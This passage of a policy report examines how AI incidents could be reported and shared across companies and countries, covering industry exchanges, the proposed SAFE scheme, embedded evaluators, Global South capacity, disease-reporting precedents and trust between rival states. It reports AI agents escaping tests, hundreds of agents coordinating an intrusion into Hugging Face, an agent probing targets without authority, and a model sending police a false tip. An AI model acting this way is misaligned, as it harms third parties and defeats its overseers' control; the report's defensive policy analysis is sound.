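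Even that wider category leaves out most of the harms in the previous section. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Luo is still responding to the user's request, and a credit model that rejects market traders may work as the lender intended, so neither counts as a control incident or a break-in. Companies with security teams would supply most of the reports, and a clinic or a welfare group would have little to send.

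McGregor acknowledges that the narrow system is a political compromise, but it may still be better than a broad one that Congress never passes. The second stage may never come, because an agency that has hired cybersecurity specialists and designed its forms around computer break-ins will find it awkward to start judging loan decisions. A government that follows the advice could reduce this risk by accepting other reports from the start, even if at first it can only store them and publish a count.

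### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

Companies have tried to get round the liability problem by sharing in confidence. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about the risks of advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three categories of information:

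- *Vulnerabilities*, such as tricks that get past a model's safeguards or data that someone has poisoned to corrupt its training.
- *Threats*, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including details of who may be behind them.
- *Capabilities of concern*, such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow, arguing that a broad exchange would give its members too many reports of little value, while a narrow one puts the teams who can fix a problem in direct contact. It also wants to keep sharing separate from legal reporting duties, because companies will withhold information if telling a competitor about a weakness means they must also tell a regulator.

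The Frontier Model Forum reports in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that, after a year, its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of known tricks and improved safety procedures. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements but gives no figures, and outsiders cannot check the claim. It plans a trial with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier developers, and is exploring how to share information with governments. Its founding mandate also mentions civil society, which is not part of the current exchange.

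The warning signs at OpenAI in May would have fitted the third category. If OpenAI had passed them on, Anthropic or Google could have checked whether their own agents were escaping from tests. Hugging Face, the company in danger, would have heard nothing because it isn't a member. The exchange also depends on what six companies notice and choose to share. A bank's faulty use of a model falls outside all three categories. So would most of the false tip's effect on the police, though the model's unexpected autonomy might qualify.

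### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance's proposal would bring in many more kinds of organisation. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published on 4 August, invites comments on a draft by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and others. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect incidents and near misses confidentially, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them.

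Members would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no authority to. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that members would report certain near misses and preserve the agent's logs. A company could not excuse itself by saying its agent believed it was in a simulation.

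| Deadline in the draft | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The draft recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control SAFE's findings, so the company whose system failed should have no veto over them. That company would have more influence over what the public learns, because the 30-day report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

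The deadlines would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case if they run from the moment a company realises what happened, because OpenAI told the victim and the public within two days of its internal alert. But under them the Australian government might have heard in August. The Philadelphia tip would probably not count under the draft's main list of reportable events, since the model neither broke in nor exposed anything confidential, but it might count as a near miss. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

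SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's reporting system for pilots. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay by the former UN official and pilot Gabriel Accascina, describes how he once strayed into restricted airspace, reported it to NASA and received limited immunity in return. The essay points out that NASA was a public body with no power to punish pilots, and that SAFE has no equivalent. Axios notes that SAFE also offers no legal protection to companies that confess. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the incidents behind the proposal, were not members of the alliance in August.

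Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's essay, objected that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place even if the pilot says nothing, whereas an AI exchange depends on companies volunteering the evidence. Lawmakers may also be reluctant to grant immunity after a summer in which AI agents escaped. Accascina replied only that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

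SAFE was still a proposal in early September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments, and there seems to have been no announcement since that it has begun work. NVIDIA launched the alliance in July and by 2 September had moved it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, expects the move to reassure companies that did not want to contribute to a project NVIDIA controlled. NVIDIA still has influence, however, because it has also bought Hugging Face.

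### Evaluators inside laboratories

Placing independent evaluators inside a company reduces the need to wait for the company's own reports. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

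Anthropic compares its visitors to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, because METR works under an agreement with the company it is examining, without the legal authority that bank examiners have. Still, a right to publish is an improvement on the Forum's exchange, where outsiders learn only what the members decide to release.

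METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how much an evaluator's findings depend on the period it examines. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that around 700 of the agents had joined the attack. But the probing that Wiedermann-Moeller discovered in September took place in May. An evaluator allowed to examine a longer period might have found it sooner.

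Six people can't read everything either, so they will have to rely on samples, AI tools and staff who tell them where to look. They could find a model's false tip in the logs and make sure the company warns the police, but they would not learn what happened after a user closed the chat window, or see into laboratories that have not let them in. All the organisations in these agreements are American or British, so they may also overlook problems that a Kenyan or Indian evaluator would think to test for.

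### Getting reports from outside the industry

A hospital in Nairobi that noticed an AI failure would have no obvious place in any of these arrangements. SAFE comes closest because its draft invites deployers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. But it focuses on security and expects members to preserve technical evidence that a small hospital may not have. Governments would attend as observers without control.

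Accascina wants SAFE to include a wider range of countries and institutions from its pilot phase, because its categories and working relationships will have formed by the end of the pilot. Public bodies such as the OECD could help define incidents and distribute the lessons without seeing confidential reports. This would give more countries a say in what SAFE looks for, and should reveal little confidential information. It would not by itself bring in new evidence, because a hospital would still need somewhere to send its report and someone to read it.

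As a modest remedy, the federal guidance of October 2026 recommends that companies training or testing advanced agents set up channels for outside reports. These channels would help a police department or a clinic only if the company accepted reports from people who have nothing but a strange message and don't know which model sent it. The company could then search its own logs for the sender, which nobody outside the company can do.

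## What taking part costs a country and what it gets back

In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system might miss an emergency. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave this example in February 2026 at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A health ministry that found this fault in a popular chatbot could warn other countries where people speak the language. But it would need staff to do so, and its government might reasonably ask what the country would get in return.

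### What a country needs before it can join

Reporting one fault takes fairly little work. Someone has to reproduce it, check it with a midwife and a native speaker, find out which model the chatbot uses and explain the findings in English to people abroad. Joint testing takes much more work. For each new language in the NAAIMES agent exercise, members had to translate 156 tasks and grade how two agents handled them, over 300 results in all. An African government would also have had to pay for four intercontinental trips to attend the network's meetings in San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul.

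Computing power is scarce too. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity and that only 5% of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need. A ministry can still question a commercial chatbot from an ordinary laptop, so the shortage matters mainly for running large downloaded models or repeating agent tests many times. Companies presumably also have less reason to give a small country with few customers access to unreleased models.

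Many governments also have nobody to send. Urvashi Aneja, whose organisation Digital Futures Lab co-founded the Global South network, said at its launch that many Global South countries are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon. The consultant Abubakari Saddiq Adams argues in CircleID's *Africa Is Adopting AI but Who Is Governing the Risks?* that a national AI strategy doesn't fill the gap, because someone still has to decide who will monitor systems and who is responsible when one fails. Even Australia, which has an institute, received OpenAI's warning about the country's health statistics portal through a public mailbox.

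Disease monitoring suggests what building capacity involves. By April 2020, 20 African countries could sequence the Covid-19 virus themselves, largely because their laboratories already worked on diseases such as HIV, tuberculosis and Ebola. Supply shortages then slowed or stopped the work in many of them. According to *The evolving SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Africa*, in the year from April 2021 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and its partners provided 24 sequencing machines, materials for 100,000 samples, training for more than 230 people and grants for ten regional hubs. AI monitoring needs less equipment, but it too would probably start faster in existing institutions and stop if the money ran out.

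### How ready are 24 governments?

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses 24 countries on public evidence. Thirteen are high-income and eight are upper-middle-income. The other three, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, form a combined lower-middle- and low-income group.

The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for AI incident reports. They used the answers to grade each country from S (the best) to D on 22 kinds of capacity, and treated the top two grades as "relatively stable arrangements". They counted laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026, and actions, such as investigations, taken since the start of 2024.

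| Capacity | Countries with stable arrangements | Minimum for the top two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing risk signals | 16 of 24 | An official body with monitoring duties and an official risk report, plus either regular reports or a public warning |
| Taking part in international bodies | 14 of 24 | Work in multilateral forums and on technical standards, plus specialist membership, joint tests or hosting a conference |
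| Cross-border notification | 7 of 24 | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus a sharing agreement or a joint notice |
| Incident reporting | 6 of 24 | An official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of handling a real incident |

These figures suggest that most of the governments can notice a danger but few have a reliable way to receive reports or pass on warnings. This contrast is partly due to the criteria, since a mandate, a risk report and one public warning were enough for a good grade on noticing signals, while a good grade on incident reporting required a legal duty and proof that officials had handled a case. Countries other than the seven also share information, but a government that had never joined a multinational exercise could not get either of the top two grades, even if it warned its neighbours every week.

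The figure of six countries with incident-reporting rules may be too high, because by May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues had found such rules only in the EU, California and New York. The World Internet Conference counts EU law for France, Germany and Italy and can count state laws for the United States, but that makes four countries at most. The two studies must define such rules differently, unless at least two more countries adopted them over the summer.

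High-income countries were much better prepared overall than the other two income groups, which had similar results. The poorest group was especially weak in technical testing and in assigning responsibility for AI systems. Upper-middle-income countries had made progress in monitoring and responding to risks, but lagged in international coordination. Funding is a wider problem, as only seven of the 24 countries had stable arrangements on the measure covering permanent staff, dedicated budgets and training for officials.

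The poorest group has only three countries, so one unusual case can change its result considerably. All three also have more than 100 million people, which makes them a poor guide to a smaller country like Malawi. The researchers chose the sample partly by how much public information was available, which probably left out the governments with the least to show. The sample also omits Kenya, though it includes the other eight countries with their own seats in NAAIMES.

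A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence. Confidential exchanges between intelligence services would not count, nor would general cybersecurity rules that never mention AI. A country that handles AI failures through its ordinary regulators may therefore look less prepared than it is.

One of the assessment's two leaders works at Cambridge and the other at Chinese institutions, and the writing group comes entirely from Chinese institutions and the World Internet Conference. China is among the countries assessed, and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent are among the contributors. These ties are a good reason to check individual grades against the published criteria, though an overgenerous grade for China would change each count in the table by only one.

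### Why a government might stay silent

Even a government with enough staff may prefer not to report a problem. Its report could put off investors or damage trust in its public services, while other countries benefit from the warning. Much of what the networks produce is free to outsiders, so membership mainly adds influence, contacts and perhaps some private information.

The choice can be written as a simple sum. Let C be the cost of preparing a report, L the loss a country expects from other people's reaction, and A the value of any help the report brings. The problem may come out anyway, with probability d, and the government would then suffer both L and an extra loss H for having hidden it. Reporting pays if

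A + d(L + H) > C + L

Suppose preparing the report costs $0.2 million, L and H are $5 million each, reporting brings no help, and the chance of discovery is 10%. The left side is then $1 million and the right side $5.2 million, so the government does better to stay silent. It would do better to report if the chance of discovery were 60%, which would raise the left side to $6 million, or if the chance stayed at 10% but the report brought help worth $4.5 million. The calculation leaves out what the warning saves other countries, which might be $100 million.

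Some evidence suggests that governments respond to the costs and benefits of reporting. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied which of 54 African countries reported meningitis to the WHO. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost about $55, more than many could afford. Governments had reason to fear that reporting cases would bring closer checks on their citizens. The share of countries reporting any cases then fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. From 1996 an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an outbreak, and the share rose by about six points a year.

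Most of the fall happened outside the "meningitis belt", the region with a long history of large outbreaks. A government in the belt could hardly claim to have no cases, so d in the formula was high there. The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a comparison, the estimated fall shrank to 3.4 points and was only marginally significant, while the rise persisted. The WHO also introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccines, which may explain some of the rise, and Laxminarayan and colleagues could not rule out other causes.

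### Omicron and the travel bans

In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a variant of the Covid-19 virus with unusually many mutations. They shared its genetic sequences through an international database, and South Africa's government joined the scientists in announcing the discovery. Within days South Africa also published information on how the variant spread and how well it evaded immunity. This helped the WHO and other countries prepare for the coming wave, according to *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments*.

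When South Africa reported the Omicron variant, the obvious risk was that other countries would isolate it, and they did. Britain was the first to stop flights, according to *Omicron*, a review of the discovery and the reaction to it. On 26 November the United States suspended entry for noncitizens who had been in any of eight southern African countries in the previous 14 days. *SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.529 (Omicron) Variant*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes the aim as delaying the variant while the United States strengthened its defences. The bans hit southern Africa's economies hard, especially tourism.

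Britain seems to have gained little from its ban. *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* traced a substantial share of England's infections to a small number of arrivals before or during the early restrictions. The variant had probably spread to several countries before anyone detected it, and travellers could bring it from those countries too. Omicron was already dominant in Britain when it lifted the ban on 15 December.

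It is hard to identify what South Africa got in return. Vaccine makers used early data on the variant to develop updated vaccines, yet southern African patients were often among the last to receive them, according to *The End of the Beginning?* Critics warned at the time that the bans would discourage other countries from reporting new variants. The meningitis study makes that plausible, but not reporting the variant might not have helped South Africa for long, because it was already abroad and a laboratory elsewhere would probably have found it soon.

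### Indonesia's influenza samples

Other countries needed Indonesia's samples of H5N1, a bird flu that can infect people, and could not get them elsewhere. Indonesia had supplied them to a WHO network that had collected influenza samples from governments for decades. The network's main laboratories, in Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States, tracked influenza and helped prepare vaccines. By the end of 2007, Indonesia had recorded 116 human cases of H5N1, more than any other country, and over 80% of the patients had died, according to Irwin's *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy*.

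Indonesian officials then learned that an Australian company had used one of their strains to develop a vaccine without their consent. The WHO also acknowledged that patents had been sought on modified versions of shared viruses. The government feared that in a pandemic foreign companies would charge more than it could afford for a vaccine made from a virus it had given away. It stopped sharing samples around the start of 2007.

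Indonesia claimed its H5N1 influenza virus samples as sovereign property and cited the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that gives countries control over their genetic resources. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, found the sovereignty claim plausible because no treaty in force when the dispute began required countries to share samples. But he thought the Convention was a poor fit because it exists to conserve living things, whereas everyone wanted to eradicate H5N1. The United States argued that withholding viruses would break the International Health Regulations that took effect in June 2007. Those rules require countries to provide "public health information", but lawyers disagreed about whether that includes virus samples.

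The WHO offered concessions quite quickly. In April 2007 six countries, including Indonesia, received $18 million in total to develop their vaccine manufacturing. Indonesia sent three samples after talks that spring and resumed some sharing in September, but it sent none in 2009. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia denies seeking payment for virus samples* (2008) reported that an adviser to Indonesia's health minister denied that the country wanted payment for samples and said it wanted affordable vaccines for developing countries. In May 2008 Indonesia agreed to share genetic sequences through GISAID, a database whose users promise to consult the supplier before they publish or make intellectual property agreements based on the data.

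WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under it, companies and other bodies outside the network that receive the viruses sign binding contracts with the WHO, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*, and manufacturers that use the network pay towards preparedness. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that these payments have reached $350 million and that 86 countries have received support. It also reports that the contracts reserve about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, although this commitment can't be tested until a pandemic occurs.

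Indonesia therefore won a better deal for developing countries, but it took four years. In the meantime, other countries had little information about H5N1 in the country with the most human cases. Experts had already recognised the need for better access to vaccines, so the refusal was not the only cause of the framework. Still, Fidler credits Indonesia's leverage with changing the politics of the issue.

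Governments have not managed to repeat the bargain for other diseases. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that rich countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries would then have no guarantee of receiving vaccines that companies made from their data. WHO's member states hope to finish the agreement by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

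### Where the comparison with AI fails

A country that finds a faulty chatbot has much less to bargain with than Indonesia had with its virus samples. The developer already has the model, which is the closest equivalent to the virus. The country holds information about someone else's product, and it loses control of that information as soon as it sends the report. An AI incident report is therefore more like a genetic sequence than a sample, and governments are still arguing about sequences.

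Developers might value some local evidence more, such as graded conversations in a low-resource language, because they would struggle to produce it themselves. Governments can also bargain as customers, which is partly why the Global South network is working on guidelines for public purchasing.

Travel bans have no good equivalent for AI either. Other countries would have no reason to shut out one that reported a faulty chatbot when their own people use the same product, and most of the blame would fall on the developer. A government has more to fear when the faulty system is its own, such as a welfare algorithm or a digital identity scheme. Reporting the fault could embarrass ministers, worry donors and lead to court cases. But there seems to be no well-documented case of a country losing investment because it reported an AI incident, so the size of L for AI is a guess.

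The benefit may also be easier to deliver than vaccines. Vaccines are scarce in a pandemic, so a dose sent to Indonesia is unavailable to other countries. A developer that corrects a chatbot on its own servers can correct it everywhere at once, at little extra cost. The reporting country then benefits automatically, provided the developer chooses to fix a fault that affects a small market. People who run a downloaded model benefit only if someone installs the new version.

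The influenza dispute also took place inside an organisation that had nearly every government as a member and decades of experience collecting samples. A country couldn't put similar pressure on NAAIMES by withholding incident reports, because the network works on testing methods.

### The burden of overlapping networks

A government that decides to take part also has to choose which bodies and meetings to join. On 2 July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a 40-member AI commission in Geneva. Munga points out that the UN's dialogue on AI governance, its scientific panel and an older forum on the information society all met in Geneva that month, with closely overlapping agendas. NAAIMES also met in July, in Seoul, and Shanghai hosted the signing of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology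 Madras, a founding partner of the Global South network, warned at the network's launch that many networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate instead of competing.

Suppose a ministry has three people working on AI and joins six bodies, each requiring ten days of travel and meetings and ten days of paperwork a year. These invented figures add up to 120 working days, or more than half of one person's year. A large ministry could absorb that work far more easily than a small one. If all six bodies accepted the same incident form, perhaps based on the OECD's 29 criteria, the small ministry could at least write each report just once.

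Overlap between networks benefits countries that the older ones left out. India has no seat in NAAIMES but helped create the Global South network. Rwanda's president co-chairs the new commission, and Africa has more policymakers on it than any other region. Influence in the commission may not be worth much, though. The commission builds on a similar body for broadband, which made more than 70 recommendations over 15 years and missed several of its more ambitious targets.

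### Reporting through existing regulators

Some countries could give the job to existing regulators instead of setting up a new institute. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* makes this case for India, which has more than a billion telecoms subscribers and no general AI law. One of its authors works for India's telecommunications department and the other for a defence ministry institute.

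India's rules cover cyberattacks and leaks of personal data, but they miss many ordinary AI failures. If a phone company's spam filter starts blocking genuine messages from clinics, for example, the company may have no duty to tell anyone, because nobody has attacked the network and no data has leaked. The proposed definition would cover disrupted or degraded service, misuse of the network, biased or unpredictable automated decisions, and harm to people, property or the environment, whether or not anyone intended it. Companies would have to report high-risk failures on a standard form to a "nodal agency", an existing government body that would collect and manage the reports.

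The main attraction of using a telecoms regulator is that it already knows which companies it oversees and has legal power over them. It can start without winning a seat abroad or getting access to an unreleased model. The threshold for reporting matters, however. For critical infrastructure, the EU's AI Act requires reports only of disruption that is both serious and irreversible, which would almost certainly exclude disruption caused by a spam filter.

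The regulator would still need people who understand AI, and phone companies would still worry about their reputations and legal liability. A telecoms scheme would also miss faults in a bank's credit model or a hospital's translation tool. India could add similar duties for banks and hospitals, but someone would then have to combine the reports. Otherwise three regulators might each receive a few complaints about the same underlying model without realising they were connected.

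Even a well-run national scheme would not warn other countries unless the agency shared its findings. Using existing staff and forms lowers C, the cost of preparing a report, but does not reduce the loss a government fears from the report becoming public. The agency could reduce that fear by describing the fault and the model to foreign regulators without naming the phone company. The regulators could then test the same model, though they would have to trust the agency's account of what happened in India.

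## Rivalry, secrecy and the limits on whom a network can admit

An Indian telecoms agency can make a report about a spam filter safe to share by leaving out the phone company's name. Leaving out names doesn't make it safe to share a report that a certain prompt gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, because recipients could use the finding to repair a model or to misuse one. Organisations therefore share such findings only with those they trust. When a network admits a new participant, it may gain a source, but its existing members may start to share less.

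### The trade-off between breadth and candour

Suppose a laboratory in a ten-member network discovers such a prompt. Telling the nine other members lets them protect their own users, but any of them might leak the prompt before a fix is ready. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. Adding an equally reliable member would raise this to 9.6%. Adding one with a 20% chance of leaking would raise it to 27%, and the laboratory might then decide to tell nobody. Admitting one distrusted member can therefore reduce what all the others learn. The laboratory acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may reflect bad relations between two governments more than the newcomer's conduct.

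Suppose each of the network's ten members comes across 40 sensitive findings a year and shares 30 of them. The newcomer would contribute another 30.

| Findings each old member shares after the admission | Total from old members | From the newcomer | Network total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 30 | 330 | +30 |
| 28 | 280 | 30 | 310 | +10 |
| 27 | 270 | 30 | 300 | 0 |
| 24 | 240 | 30 | 270 | −30 |

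Suppose a new member would share 30 findings with a network of ten, but its presence would make the existing members withhold more of their own. Admitting it increases the total number of findings shared only if each existing member withholds fewer than three extra findings. In a network of thirty, one extra withheld finding per member would cancel the same gain, so a small drop in trust loses more findings in a large network.

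These counts could mislead in either direction. Members would probably hold back their most dangerous findings first, so the lost reports might matter more than the ones gained. But the old members' reports may largely overlap, and the newcomer's 30 may all cover findings that no other member has reported.

IAPS lists some information that carries little of this risk, namely how a country set up its institute, which models to test and for what, the software for running tests, and the definition of an incident. Institutes have more reason to withhold a model's design or techniques for drawing out its full abilities, since a rival could use either to build stronger systems. Sharing test results can also leave the network's members knowing less, because a company that expects its results to reach ten governments may refuse to let even one of them test its model.

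NAAIMES mostly works with the safer kinds of information, and anyone can read its published guidance. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to exclude a country from its present work, though it would be a much stronger one for excluding that country from an exchange of information about weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

### China outside the network

Shortly before NAAIMES first met, China had no official national AI safety institute, but several Chinese organisations did similar work. IAPS mentions the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a test of whether models help users with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and CAICT, a think tank within the industry ministry, which evaluates models. The larger obstacle to admitting China was political, as the United States in particular had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI.

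China has meanwhile promoted bodies of its own. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report for the World Internet Conference by a largely Chinese group led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, proposes a system centred on the United Nations. It lists NAAIMES as an American initiative and the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a Chinese one. It also argues that export controls make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. By September 2026 a foreign reporter was describing the new organisation as recently founded, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's account of a Chinese foreign ministry briefing, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China also has an AI centre with the BRICS group of emerging economies.

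These bodies may reach places that NAAIMES does not. Contributors to the 2025 report include people from Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, a Brazilian university and an Arab technology organisation. But contacts like these are not a monitoring system. The group used AIM data to chart the rise in AI incidents, so it depends on the same news coverage as everyone else.

### The exchange about copying

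On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would use the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. Their main concern was *distillation*, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. According to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, the companies planned to detect such attempts together and report on them publicly. FDD calls the copying theft, but developers also routinely distil their own models, so the dispute is about permission. OpenAI and Microsoft had accused China's DeepSeek after it released its R1 model in January 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese firms in February 2026.

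The American companies can't share freely even with each other. In 2014, US competition authorities said in guidance that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, but made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. FDD points out that finding copiers may require companies to exchange large amounts of customer data. A proposed government-led centre for sharing information about AI threats might have given them a clearer arrangement, but in February 2026 an official said there was no timetable for it.

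The April exchange probably makes it harder to bring Chinese laboratories into an exchange about safety. If an engineer in Hangzhou found a prompt that defeated the safeguards of both their own laboratory's model and Claude, they would have to show their conversations with Claude to report it properly. Anthropic would then see that a Chinese competitor had sent its model many unusual prompts, which might also look like an attempt at distillation. The Forum's rule that members use reports only for safety and security would do little to reassure the engineer if members regard copying as a security threat. American companies would also worry that describing in detail how they spot suspicious accounts could help a competitor avoid detection.

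This effect is inferred, since the Forum's general exchange had no Chinese participants who could have left. A separate host, with a written promise not to use safety reports as evidence of copying, would remove some of the difficulty, though Chinese laboratories would still have to believe the promise.

### Security against detection

Security is one reason to exclude some organisations from a network, because attackers can use a weakness until somebody repairs it. The Chinese-linked hackers who used Claude Code for espionage would have benefited from a list of such weaknesses. A Chinese laboratory might sincerely promise to keep a weakness secret and still be unable to refuse a demand from its government. Chinese participants could reasonably have the same doubt about American companies. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury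 Secretary Scott Bessent argues more broadly that American laboratories must preserve their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. On that view, even a safety technique could be too valuable to share if it also helped to build better models.

Including China could help a network detect frontier dangers, because China is one of the few places where they could begin. Outsiders can download and test many Chinese models, but only after their release. They can't see what went wrong in training or in internal tests, where the Hugging Face intrusion began. If a Chinese company's agents had been responsible, Hugging Face would have had the same unexplained logs, but it would have shared no network with the Chinese government that could have helped identify the source.

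Both cases are fairly strong, but they concern different information. The security case applies mainly to unrepaired weaknesses and to methods for building or testing powerful models. Much of the detection benefit would come from a short warning that an agent had escaped, with enough detail for victims to recognise it. China could send or receive such a warning without full membership of a network.

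Some Chinese experts seem open to such cooperation. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, speakers opposed American executives' calls to slow AI development but supported work with the United States on safety. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Gong was not announcing government policy, and a domestic reporting requirement would not by itself mean that reports were shared with other countries.

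### How FIRST manages trust

Computer security teams have dealt with the same trade-off for more than three decades. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990, is an association of teams that respond to computer emergencies. Its more than 700 member teams come from over 100 countries and include national emergency centres and teams at banks, universities and technology companies. China's national team joined in 2002.

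A team that wants full membership of FIRST needs two existing members to sponsor it, and a sponsor visits to check how the applicant works. The sponsors risk their own reputations if they vouch for a careless team. Sponsorship lets FIRST admit teams from countries that distrust each other, but it favours applicants who already know a member. A hospital group in a country with no member teams might struggle to find even one sponsor.

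FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely a message may be shared. Red limits a message to the people who received it, and clear allows anyone to see it. A member of a very large association can therefore still send its most sensitive findings to only a few people. An AI network could easily adopt the same system. This would preserve some of the candour that would be lost if members had to share everything with the whole network, though recipients could still ignore the labels.

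Governments can still override these arrangements. In September 2019, FIRST suspended Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, citing changes in US export rules. FIRST is registered in the United States, and the US government had placed Huawei on a trade blacklist that May. China's national team kept its membership. Journalists reported at the time that the suspension could slow Huawei's access to information about new vulnerabilities. Phone companies in many countries use Huawei equipment, so slower repairs would also have affected their customers.

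The second suspension was broader. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended all its Russian and Belarusian teams. Sanctions had made it legally risky for an American organisation to serve them, and teams defending Ukrainian networks could hardly be expected to confide in teams close to the Russian state. It is unclear how much detection suffered in either case, because there seems to be no public estimate of how many warnings each side missed. But both cases show that a network can lose a major company, or every team in a country, because of events that have little to do with how those members handled information.

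The choice of host therefore matters for an AI network. *Safer together*, an article on how to organise NAAIMES, compares a secretariat that rotates between countries, one that stays in a single country, and one inside a body such as the UN or the OECD. A UN or OECD host could offer legal immunity and a more neutral setting, but its procedures might delay responses to new dangers. If the Linux Foundation hosted SAFE, the company exchange proposed in August, SAFE would be exposed to American export rules much as FIRST is.

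### Could tiers of membership help?

Researchers have proposed several ways for China to exchange some information with other countries without receiving everything. The table lists the information that each could be used to share.

| Arrangement | Could carry | Would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Core membership | Everything the network shares, including sensitive test results | Unreleased models and secrets that companies give to one government |
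| Associate membership | Testing methods, incident definitions, selected results | Unrepaired weaknesses |
| Observer status | Expert advice on a particular project | Most shared files |
| US–China channel | Urgent facts about malfunctions, escaped systems and thefts by third parties | Attacks by either state, slow harms |
| Rapid-response network | Data on harms that cross borders, within 24 to 48 hours | Anything that a member does not class as an incident |

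IAPS proposed three tiers of membership for NAAIMES. Core members would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members would join working groups and see some of the material, but would not vote. Observers could be companies, universities, international organisations or individual experts.

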